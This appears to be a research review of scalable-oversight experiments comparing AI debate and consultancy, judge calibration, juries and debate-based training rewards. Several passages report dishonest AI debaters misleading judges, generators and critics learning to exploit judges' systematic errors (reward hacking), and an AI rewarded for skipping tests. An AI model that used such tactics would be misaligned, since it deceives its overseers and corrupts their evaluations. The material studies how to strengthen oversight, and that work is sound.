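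The human consultants were good at defending wrong answers, and misled judges in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for one. GPT-4 was much worse at this. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, because when they caught it in a clumsy lie, they could tell which answer was true. GPT-4 was also a poor debater. Its debates contained about a third as much newly quoted text per round as the human ones, and judges complained that they could not get it to quote more.

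The lack of a clear difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence against debate. The sample was also small, with about 80 sessions for each method, so the two-point gap in favour of consultancy is statistically compatible with a true advantage for debate of around ten points.

Khan and colleagues got a clearer result with AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds. In the final test, 21 human judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions. They were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. On a separate set of questions, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time. Letting judges ask questions during debates, rather than only read a finished transcript, made no difference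 to their accuracy.

Judges also had lower Brier scores after debates, which Khan and colleagues interpret as better calibration. But the Brier score also falls when judges are right more often. A judge who is always 78% confident and is right 78% of the time is perfectly calibrated and would score 0.172. At 88% confidence and accuracy, the judge would be just as well calibrated but would score 0.106.

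These judges were underconfident after debates, perhaps partly because Khan and colleagues did not let anyone report more than 95% confidence. Michael and colleagues' judges, by contrast, were overconfident at the top of the scale. The confidence ratings in Khan and colleagues' study were still useful. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them. Combining several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

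Both research teams read the sessions that judges got wrong. In consultancies, the most common problem was that the judge could not get a dishonest adviser to reveal the key evidence, which contributed to 52% of the errors in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies and 74% of those in Khan and colleagues' study. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest side had good evidence but failed to use it, which contributed to 46% and 67% of the errors, respectively. More skilled advisers would probably make the problem in consultancies more common and the one in debates less common, although a better dishonest debater might offset some of the improvement in debates.

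In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns, written by people, did not help judges correctly answer questions from the same collection of stories. The debates may have been too short. A quarter of the mistaken verdicts in Michael and colleagues' human debates came from judges who had stopped after one round. However, Khan and colleagues' AI judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds, so short debates can work. Elasky and colleagues cite Parrish and colleagues' results as a sign that debate helps less when the judge can see the passage. If so, debaters in the other experiments help partly by finding the relevant lines for judges who have no other access to them.

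### Claims that judges already have beliefs about

People are more likely to have an opinion about vaccines than about an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged whether factual claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They answered before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

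| Judges' views on COVID-19 | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. It beat consultancy by 15 points among people with mainstream views, whose accuracy fell with consultancy, and by 5 points among sceptics, whose accuracy rose with it. This difference between the groups could have been due to chance (p = 0.13 in a model that allowed for repeated judgements by the same person), although Rahman and colleagues emphasise the larger benefit for people with mainstream views.

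Consultancy also made some people surer of their mistakes. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20 points after consultancy and 10 after debate. The Brier scores, where lower is better, were 0.335 for consultancy and 0.231 for debate. Judges would have scored 0.25 by saying 50% every time. Differences in accuracy account for less than a third of the gap between consultancy and debate, since judges whose stated confidence always matched their overall accuracy rate would have scored 0.24 and 0.21. Judges were overconfident after both, but much more so after consultancy.

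Rahman and colleagues also used claims about climate change, but only with AI judges, so the results for people apply to COVID-19 alone.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, removed the hidden information. They wrote pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it funded research into them and concluded that they were not viable. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides without a source text, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. The researchers also asked each judge a general question, such as whether anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges had answered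 it wrongly.

The study analysed judgements by 507 people in five conditions. In the main debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce. Average confidence in the consultancy group rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant (p = 0.028), but the group had only 92 people. Fifty-three of them were right at the end, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 47% to 67%, so the final accuracy on its own is not distinguishable from guessing. It is also not clearly higher than the 48.8% accuracy of the 80 people in the consultancy group.

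The main debate group's 16-point gain looks larger because the group started low, at 41%, probably by chance. About half the judges held a false general belief, so each group should have started near 50%, and the other four started between 50% and 52%. Someone who guesses wrong and later guesses again has an even chance of being right, so part of the rise could have happened without any debate.

The rates at which people changed their answers are more informative, because people who are just guessing again will switch equally often whether they started right or wrong. Of the 54 people in the debate group who started wrong, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer. Of the 38 who started right, 4 (11%) switched to the wrong one. The debates therefore moved people towards the truth. In the consultancy group, people switched about as often whether they started wrong (41%) or right (44%), as they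 would if they were guessing again.

Two of the other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it, either with other people or with two AI models. Including their verdicts from before the discussion brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59% (confidence interval about 53% to 64%), which is better than chance. A gain of about ten points is therefore a better estimate of the debate's effect on these judges than 16. Even after the debate, people in the main group who started with a false general belief were right only 44% of the time, up from 20%.

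### Confidence and voting

Carro and colleagues also checked whether confident verdicts were more reliable. In a sample that combined judges from the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all verdicts were right. Judges gave 27.6% of the verdicts with a confidence of at least 85, and 75.0% of those were right. This subset contained only about 60 verdicts, so the true figure could be ten points higher or lower. The judges rated their confidence from "not at all" to "extremely", not as a probability, but if one reads the ratings as probabilities, they were overconfident even in these verdicts.

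To test voting, the researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three, where all three had read the same debate. The researchers combined the verdicts afterwards, so group members didn't have to talk to each other. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes in proportion to confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

Most of the benefit of voting here is what simple probability predicts. If each judge is right 59% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three will be right about 63% of the time. Weighting votes by confidence added two correct groups out of 72, which is too few to show that it works better than a plain majority. Khan and colleagues' larger gains from the same method are better evidence, although their judges were much more accurate to begin with.

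Discussing a debate in small groups did not improve people's accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose by another five points.

### AI systems as judges

Carro and colleagues had several AI models judge the same debates. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85% to 79%, a fall that could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%.

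The study's title says that weaker AI models do not correct their judgements through debate, but the leading AI judges still ended far more accurate than the people, who were right less than 60% of the time. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so they had less to learn from a debate and more correct answers that a persuasive wrong argument could overturn. When the researchers instead told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief, debate made it slightly less accurate (13% to 8%), and consultancy made it more accurate (11% to 21%). The instructions asked the model both to stay in character and to change its mind for good reasons, so it may have resisted correction because it was following instructions.

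The researchers also put AI judges into panels. When all the judges in a panel were copies of one model, outvoted judges with a true general belief gave up the right answer more often than outvoted judges with a false general belief adopted the right answer. The pattern reversed in panels of different models. Carro and colleagues suggest that the result from the single-model panels could challenge the assumption that the truth is easier to defend. The evidence is weak because the judges were holding discussions rather than debates, and some may have switched only because they were outvoted. In panels of three that did not have to agree, outvoted judges changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority.

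Elasky and colleagues explain more specifically when debate helps an AI judge. A model wrote an answer to a programming or logic problem and argued for it, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model that could see the whole problem judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, adding the critic lowered the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points without making it reject noticeably more right answers. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit.

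Five pairings are not many, and the three that benefited also involved the most capable models. But the account also fits Carro and colleagues' results. A debater can only help a judge who lacks something the debater has and who can tell when the debater has supplied it.

### Why the results differ

| Study and advisers | What the advisers had that judges lacked | Judges beforehand | After debate | After consultancy |
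|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, people | The story | No opinion | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 | The story | No opinion | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | The story | 60% | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues, GPT-4o | Reference sources | 61–63% | 70% | 60% |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 | General knowledge | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 58% | 49% |

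The studies mostly agree on debate's advantage over consultancy, which was nine or ten points in every row except the one for GPT-4 in Michael and colleagues' study. Judges' accuracy after a debate varied much more, from 58% to 88%.

Hidden information probably explains most of that variation. In the story experiments, a single verified quotation could settle a question the judge knew nothing about. Carro and colleagues' debaters could only make assertions, so when one said that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and the other said that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, a judge who did not already know had little to go on except plausibility. Rahman and colleagues' debaters could cite sources, which puts them between these two cases, and their judges' accuracy was also in between. Khan and colleagues found something similar with AI judges. When the debaters and judge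 were the same model with the same information, debate did worse on nine of ten sets of questions than the best way of asking the model directly. No one has varied hidden information with human judges while keeping the questions and debaters the same, so the different kinds of question may also matter.

The strength of the advisers explains some of the differences between debate and consultancy. Consultancy does badly when the adviser can defend a wrong answer well, as the human consultants could and GPT-4 could not. But the choice of model cannot be the only explanation, because Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4, without selecting its best arguments, when they began their work with human judges, and debate still did better than consultancy. Their prompts, their judges or chance may explain why their result differed from Michael and colleagues' result.

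Judges' prior beliefs seem to have only a limited effect on how much debate helps them. Mainstream and sceptical judges gained equally in Rahman and colleagues' study. In Carro and colleagues' main debate group, judges with a false general belief gained 24 points and the others 9, but those with the false belief started at 20% and had more room to improve. Strong beliefs do limit judges' final accuracy. Debate adds little for AI judges, and the main reason seems to be that they already know the answer.

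All these comparisons using human judges have a consultant who is wrong half the time, which makes debate look better than it would against a more reliable consultant. Across the cases in Rahman and colleagues' study, judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the right answer and 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. If judges kept responding this way, a consultant that was right more than about 70% of the time would leave them more accurate than a debate did. For the human advisers in Michael and colleagues' study, that threshold is roughly 86%. Elasky and colleagues avoided the problem by letting the model argue for its own answer, and debate still helped in three of their five pairings, but their judges were AI systems.

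Someone looking for errors needs to know which kinds of mistakes judges make, as well as how accurate they are overall. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 900 are right, and people judge them at the rates in Rahman and colleagues' study. They would accept about 63 of the 100 wrong answers after consultancies and about 30 after debates. But they would also reject about 145 of the 900 right answers after consultancies and about 270 after debates. Recchia and colleagues' participants, who read an argument for each answer, faced a similar trade-off. Whether debate is worth using therefore depends on how much harm a missed error does and whether somebody can recheck the answers that judges reject.

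## Using human judgements to train and check AI systems

Developers use human judgements to reward a model during training and, afterwards, to estimate how often its answers are correct. In both cases, they treat approval as evidence that an answer is correct. The strength of this evidence depends on how much more often people approve correct answers than incorrect ones.

### What one approval is worth

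If a credence of 90% counts as approval, the judge in the 100-answer example approves 52 of the 60 right answers (87%) and 28 of the 40 wrong ones (70%). Of the 80 approved answers, 65% are right, compared with 60% of all 100 answers. If a developer trained a model to imitate only the approved answers, more than a third of its examples would be wrong.

Disapproval is rarer but stronger evidence, since it multiplies the odds by 0.44 and lowers the chance that the answer is right to 40%.

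Approval rates are also a poor way to compare models. This judge would approve 80% of the answers from a model that is right 60% of the time and 81% from one that is right 66% of the time, so one point of approval corresponds to six points of accuracy. A model can therefore seem much more accurate when its wrong answers have only become slightly more convincing. If the judge approved 75% of wrong answers instead of 70%, a model that was still right 60% of the time would get 82% approval, and a developer unaware of the change would conclude that it was right 72% of the time.

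Often people say only which of two answers they prefer, and these preferences may have even less to do with correctness. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) ranked medical AI models by how often they won blinded comparisons and scored them on clinical safety. Some of the most preferred models had substantial rates of safety failures, while some with much better safety scores ranked considerably lower in preference.

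Wrong approvals and wrong rejections may not do equal harm. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. That seems correct when judges make occasional mistakes. But if they regularly reject right answers of a certain kind, such as those that use unfamiliar methods or honestly admit doubt, the model will learn to avoid giving such answers.

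### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Developers can ask several people to judge each answer. Suppose three judges have the same approval rates as the one above, and their errors are independent, so one judge's mistake about an answer makes the others no more likely to get it wrong. Unanimous approval then multiplies the odds that the answer is right by 1.24 three times, raising the chance to 74%. If the judges always make the same mistakes, the chance stays at 65%, the same as with one approval.

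| Rule for accepting an answer | Right answers accepted (of 60) | Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge approves | 52 | 28 | 65% |
| All three approve, independent errors | 39 | 14 | 74% |
| At least two of three approve, independent errors | 57 | 31 | 65% |
| All three approve, identical errors | 52 | 28 | 65% |

A majority vote doesn't help here, even if the judges' errors are independent. Each judge approves 70% of wrong answers, so a majority of 100 judges would approve nearly everything. The developer has to require more than a majority. Out of 100 independent judges, about 87 would approve a right answer and about 70 would approve a wrong one. Requiring at least 79 approvals would accept about 99% of right answers and only 3% of wrong ones.

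Real judges share some of their errors, because they read the same text and often lack the same knowledge. Suppose 60 answers are right and 40 are wrong, and half of the wrong ones look exactly like right ones. If judges approve 87% of that half and 53% of the other half, each judge still approves 70% of wrong answers overall. A large panel could reject the 20 wrong answers that look wrong, but it would accept the other 20 along with the 60 right ones. However many judges the developer added, no more than 75% of the accepted answers would be right.

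A model in training can learn to exploit errors that judges share. If a judge approves a wrong answer through a momentary lapse, the generator gains nothing by giving a similar answer again, because the judge probably won't repeat the lapse. Over thousands of ratings, judges approve right answers more often than wrong ones, and the lapses only slow the learning. But judges approve a wrong answer that looks right to everyone as often as they approve a right one. If the generator in the example learned to make all its wrong answers look right to everyone, its approval rate would rise from 80% to 87% while it was still right only 60% of the time. Judges would then approve right and wrong answers equally often, so their approval would no longer help identify the right ones.

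Wen and colleagues' judges approved more wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF, although in the story experiment the model had little chance of finding the right answers.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata raised the same concern about debate in 2026. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, they argued that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a diverse jury might prevent this but adding judges with the same biases would not.

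Experiments with AI juries support the point about shared biases. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of judges that were copies of one model. At a correlation of 0.7, averaging three judges reduces random error only as much as 1.25 independent judges would, and even an enormous panel would do no better than about 1.4. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, the best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that juries were less easily swayed by superficial features than single AI judges, but that apologies and the order of the answers still influenced them.

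Carro and colleagues tested diversity more directly by having panels of seven AI judges discuss debates. Some judges had been told to start with true beliefs and others with false ones. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels that mixed different models, while accuracy went from 51% to 48% in panels where every judge was the same model. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference. The judges in the diverse panels also had different personas, so the benefit may have come from the personas, the models or both.

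Members of human juries may make more varied errors. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of three people, the gain was about what would be expected if their errors were independent. But the debaters in that study were not trained against those judges, and the concern is that such training would teach debaters to exploit the errors that judges share.

### Recalibrating judges

Developers can correct a judge's credences without changing the judge. They give the judge questions with known answers, measure how often answers given a credence of 90% or 60% are right, and replace each credence with the matching frequency. For the judge in the example, 90% becomes 65% and 60% becomes 40%. This improves the Brier score from 0.288 to 0.230, which is better than the 0.240 that comes from giving every answer 60%.

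Recalibration removes all the overconfidence but doesn't make the judge better at telling true answers from false ones. The AUC is still 0.58 because the judge's ratings stay in the same order. If developers use only that order, for example to reward the higher-rated of two answers, recalibration changes nothing. It helps when they have to choose a cut-off or combine ratings from judges who use the scale differently. Without it, someone who says 90% about everything would have more influence on the combined rating than a cautious judge with better information.

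Recalibration requires many answers already known to be right or wrong. A developer would need about 370 answers rated 60% to measure their accuracy to within five percentage points. This judge gives that rating to only one answer in five, so the test would require over 1,800 questions.

The correction also goes out of date when the model improves. Suppose the model is now right 95% of the time, and the judge still gives ratings of 90% and 60% to the same shares of right and wrong answers. The judge's original credences would have a Brier score of 0.062. Correcting them to 65% and 40% would raise the score to 0.164, which is more than twice as bad. A developer can avoid this by keeping the factors 1.24 and 0.44, which don't depend on how often the model is right, and multiplying them by the new odds that an answer is right. Even these factors will change if the new model's errors are harder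 to spot.

Questions with known answers may also be a poor guide, because developers need human judgement most on questions whose answers nobody can look up, and people may make different errors on those.

### Acting only on confident judgements

A developer can set uncertain verdicts aside or send them to a specialist instead of correcting them. How much this helps depends on how well the judge's confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones.

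For the judge in the example, using the ratings to choose which answers to check hardly helps. Suppose a specialist who is always right can check 20 of the 100 answers. If the specialist checks the 20 that the judge rated 60%, and the developer accepts the other 80, 72 of the 100 final verdicts will be right. If the specialist checks 20 answers at random and the developer uses the judge's ratings for the rest, about 71 will be right. The difference is small because the judge gave most of the wrong answers a rating of 90%.

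The judges of AI debates in the study by Khan and colleagues were much better at telling when they might be wrong. Dropping the least confident third of their verdicts raised their accuracy from 88% to 94%. At those rates, a specialist who corrected the errors in the uncertain third would raise overall accuracy to about 96%, compared with about 92% for a random third.

Discarding less confident verdicts can mean collecting many more judgements. In Carro and colleagues' study, the most confident verdicts were right 75% of the time but made up only 28% of the total, so a developer would need about 3,600 judgements to obtain 1,000 of this quality. The discarded questions would also be mostly the hard ones. Leaving them out of training gives the model no guidance where people are unsure, and leaving them out of a test overstates the model's performance.

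In training, a confidence filter also lets through convincing wrong answers, because judges approve them confidently, and it removes many of the cases in which a judge noticed something odd. A developer can guard against this by having specialists check a random sample of the confident verdicts as well as the doubtful ones.

### People and AI systems as judges

AI judges are cheaper and faster than people. Developers already use them to supply rewards in training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Whether AI judges do as well as people depends on the task.

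In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that human judges did better than AI judges in every format tested. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues found that people and ordinary AI judges were about equally accurate (70.1% and 69.8%), while AI judges told to adopt human-like personas reached 78.5%. In 2026, leading models did far better than people at judging factual claims in a study by Carro and colleagues, though most of the claims were already within the models' knowledge.

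The best test of AI judgement on questions without known answers uses research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the scores that researchers felt strongly confident about, and paired proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. AI models then had to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

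The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. The test had only 92 pairs, so each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, and the models can't be ranked reliably. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with people, since Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different prompts.

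However, *TASTE* measures agreement between people, not whether the preferred research would have succeeded. Baig and colleagues chose the pairs for strong human preferences, which favours human judges. A researcher and a model could also have equally good judgement about research but weigh its merits differently. A commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal, and pointed out that the model used little reasoning and had no web search. Both may therefore have performed below their best.

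*SoundnessBench* (2026) found that AI judges persistently overrated the soundness of methods in machine learning proposals. People make the same kind of error when they too readily approve wrong answers, which suggests that an AI judge would not always correct a human judge's mistakes.

An AI judge can also give scores close to people's without sharing their preferences. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), GPT-4.1's scores for research ideas were closer to a human panel's average than an individual reviewer's were, but it was worse than individual reviewers at ranking the ideas as the panel did. Like a judge who says 60% every time, it could be close on average and still be a poor guide to which of two answers is better, the comparison that training mainly depends on.

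### Debate as a source of training rewards

Any judge makes some systematic errors, so researchers have tried letting the judge hear from an opponent of the generator during training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Reward hacking means earning a higher reward without doing the task better.

A version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generator, solved competition maths problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its answers were right. In the basic version, the judge read only the solution. In the debate version, it also read a critique by a second copy of the generator, the critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The generator's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the rest, so six votes out of eight would give the generator 0.75 and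 the critic 0.25. The generator and critic both improved through training, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in a comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.7% |
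| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. More importantly, accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak as training continued. Without one, accuracy fell after the peak while rewards kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. On tasks where nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that remains safe if they train for too long.

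Averaging the judge's eight votes reduces its random errors but not its systematic ones, because all the votes come from one model. In the experiment, the generator still learned to exploit these systematic errors when it had no opponent.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it began to win on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which may also have kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. They think players trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the generator's accuracy rose but the critic misled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the different result partly to that experiment's easier problems, most of which the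 model could solve before training.

In a blog post with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain why the method can work even if the critic is dishonest. Developers release only the generator and discard the critic, so the critic's behaviour matters only if it makes the generator worse. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side. But the method depends on both players trying to win, because two models that already shared a hidden aim could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore propose debate for training models that aren't yet seriously misaligned.

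Elasky and colleagues suggest testing in advance whether a critic knows more than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's objections. Developers can run these tests only on questions with known answers, so they would have to assume that the results also hold for other questions.

In this kind of training, people no longer judge individual answers. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to become normal, since a single attempt at a long task can take millions of tokens. People would write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the method. But auditors face the same problems as other judges. Suppose an auditor with the approval rates in the example reviews 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong. The auditor would flag 30 of the wrong outputs and 1,320 of the right ones, so only one in 45 flagged outputs would be wrong, and 70 wrong outputs would be missed.

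### Studying judges before relying on them

In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that AI safety researchers needed to use social science methods to study human judges. Debate can work only if people can recognise the better argument, and researchers can test this with human debaters before AI systems can debate well enough to replace them. Michael and colleagues' experiments with human debaters followed this approach.

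The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since turned the idea into a list of research questions. Its *Cognitive Science* includes questions about whether developers should give less weight to uncertain verdicts or poorly calibrated judges, whether they should pool several people's ratings, and whether judges should discuss their views first. It also includes a question about how long judges should spend on each answer. If they spend longer, developers get fewer ratings, and earlier research suggests that people should decide quickly on very hard questions as well as very easy ones.

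In *TASTE*, researchers' agreement rose from 53% before discussion to 68% after it, but the second figure includes only strongly confident judgements, which explains some of the rise. Researchers were compared with others who had discussed the proposals separately, so the rise can't be explained by people giving in to their discussion partners. Some disagreements had simple causes, such as one person misreading a proposal. Carro and colleagues found no gain in accuracy when people discussed AI debates. Discussion may help more when people have different information or have overlooked something than when nobody in the group knows the answer.

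AISI also identifies ideas that nobody has properly tested on people. Early experiments at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed cross-examination as a remedy in 2020, but later experiments, such as those by Michael and colleagues, did not use it. AISI wants tests of how a long stream of harmless outputs affects auditors, because people find it hard to stay attentive when problems are rare.

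Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026) make the broader case for this research in *AI alignment is a human problem*. They list five weaknesses in human supervision: biased judgements that change with context, conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining what would have happened otherwise, and too little expertise to check the work. Pooling or calibrating judgements more carefully could reduce some of these weaknesses, but would do little about missing expertise. When people disagree about values, there may also be no correct answer to calibrate against.

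Other researchers have tried to design methods that work even when judges make errors that no one has located. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving assumes that a judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, but that these could be any questions, including the ones that suit a dishonest debater. He proposes a debate in which one debater argues that a claim is true, while the opponent tries to refute it and can also alter some of the judge's answers. A claim that survives this should survive the judge's real mistakes, provided there are no more of them than assumed.

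Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, asked Irving how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the important questions have no known answers. Researchers can measure the error rate on questions they can check, but they have to assume it is similar on questions they can't. The rate also depends on which questions come up, which a model in training can affect through the claims it makes.

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré proposed in 2025 that developers model what judges believe about an AI's behaviour and use this to interpret their feedback. Suppose a judge rates a program highly because they believe it passed its tests, when the AI never ran them. Developers who take the rating at face value reward the AI for skipping the tests, but if they know what the judge believed, they can treat the rating as approval of programs that pass. The proposal is theoretical, and it needs a good account of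 the judge's beliefs, which is harder to obtain when developers don't know what the AI did either.

More basically, any such method may not keep up with improving AI. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured how often weaker AI systems successfully oversaw stronger ones in four games, including debate. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given difference in skill, but success rates fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger.

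Supporters of debate can reply that the critic improves along with the generator, because both are the same model. Kenton and colleagues found some support for this. When they made the judge weaker, the generator learned to exploit it faster, but another round of debate made up for the difference. But the gap in ability between judge and generator was modest. The original judge could solve 67% of the new problems itself, while the best generator trained with debate solved 75%. People may one day have to judge work on problems they cannot solve, and the critic's objections will help them only if they can still tell a sound objection from a false one.
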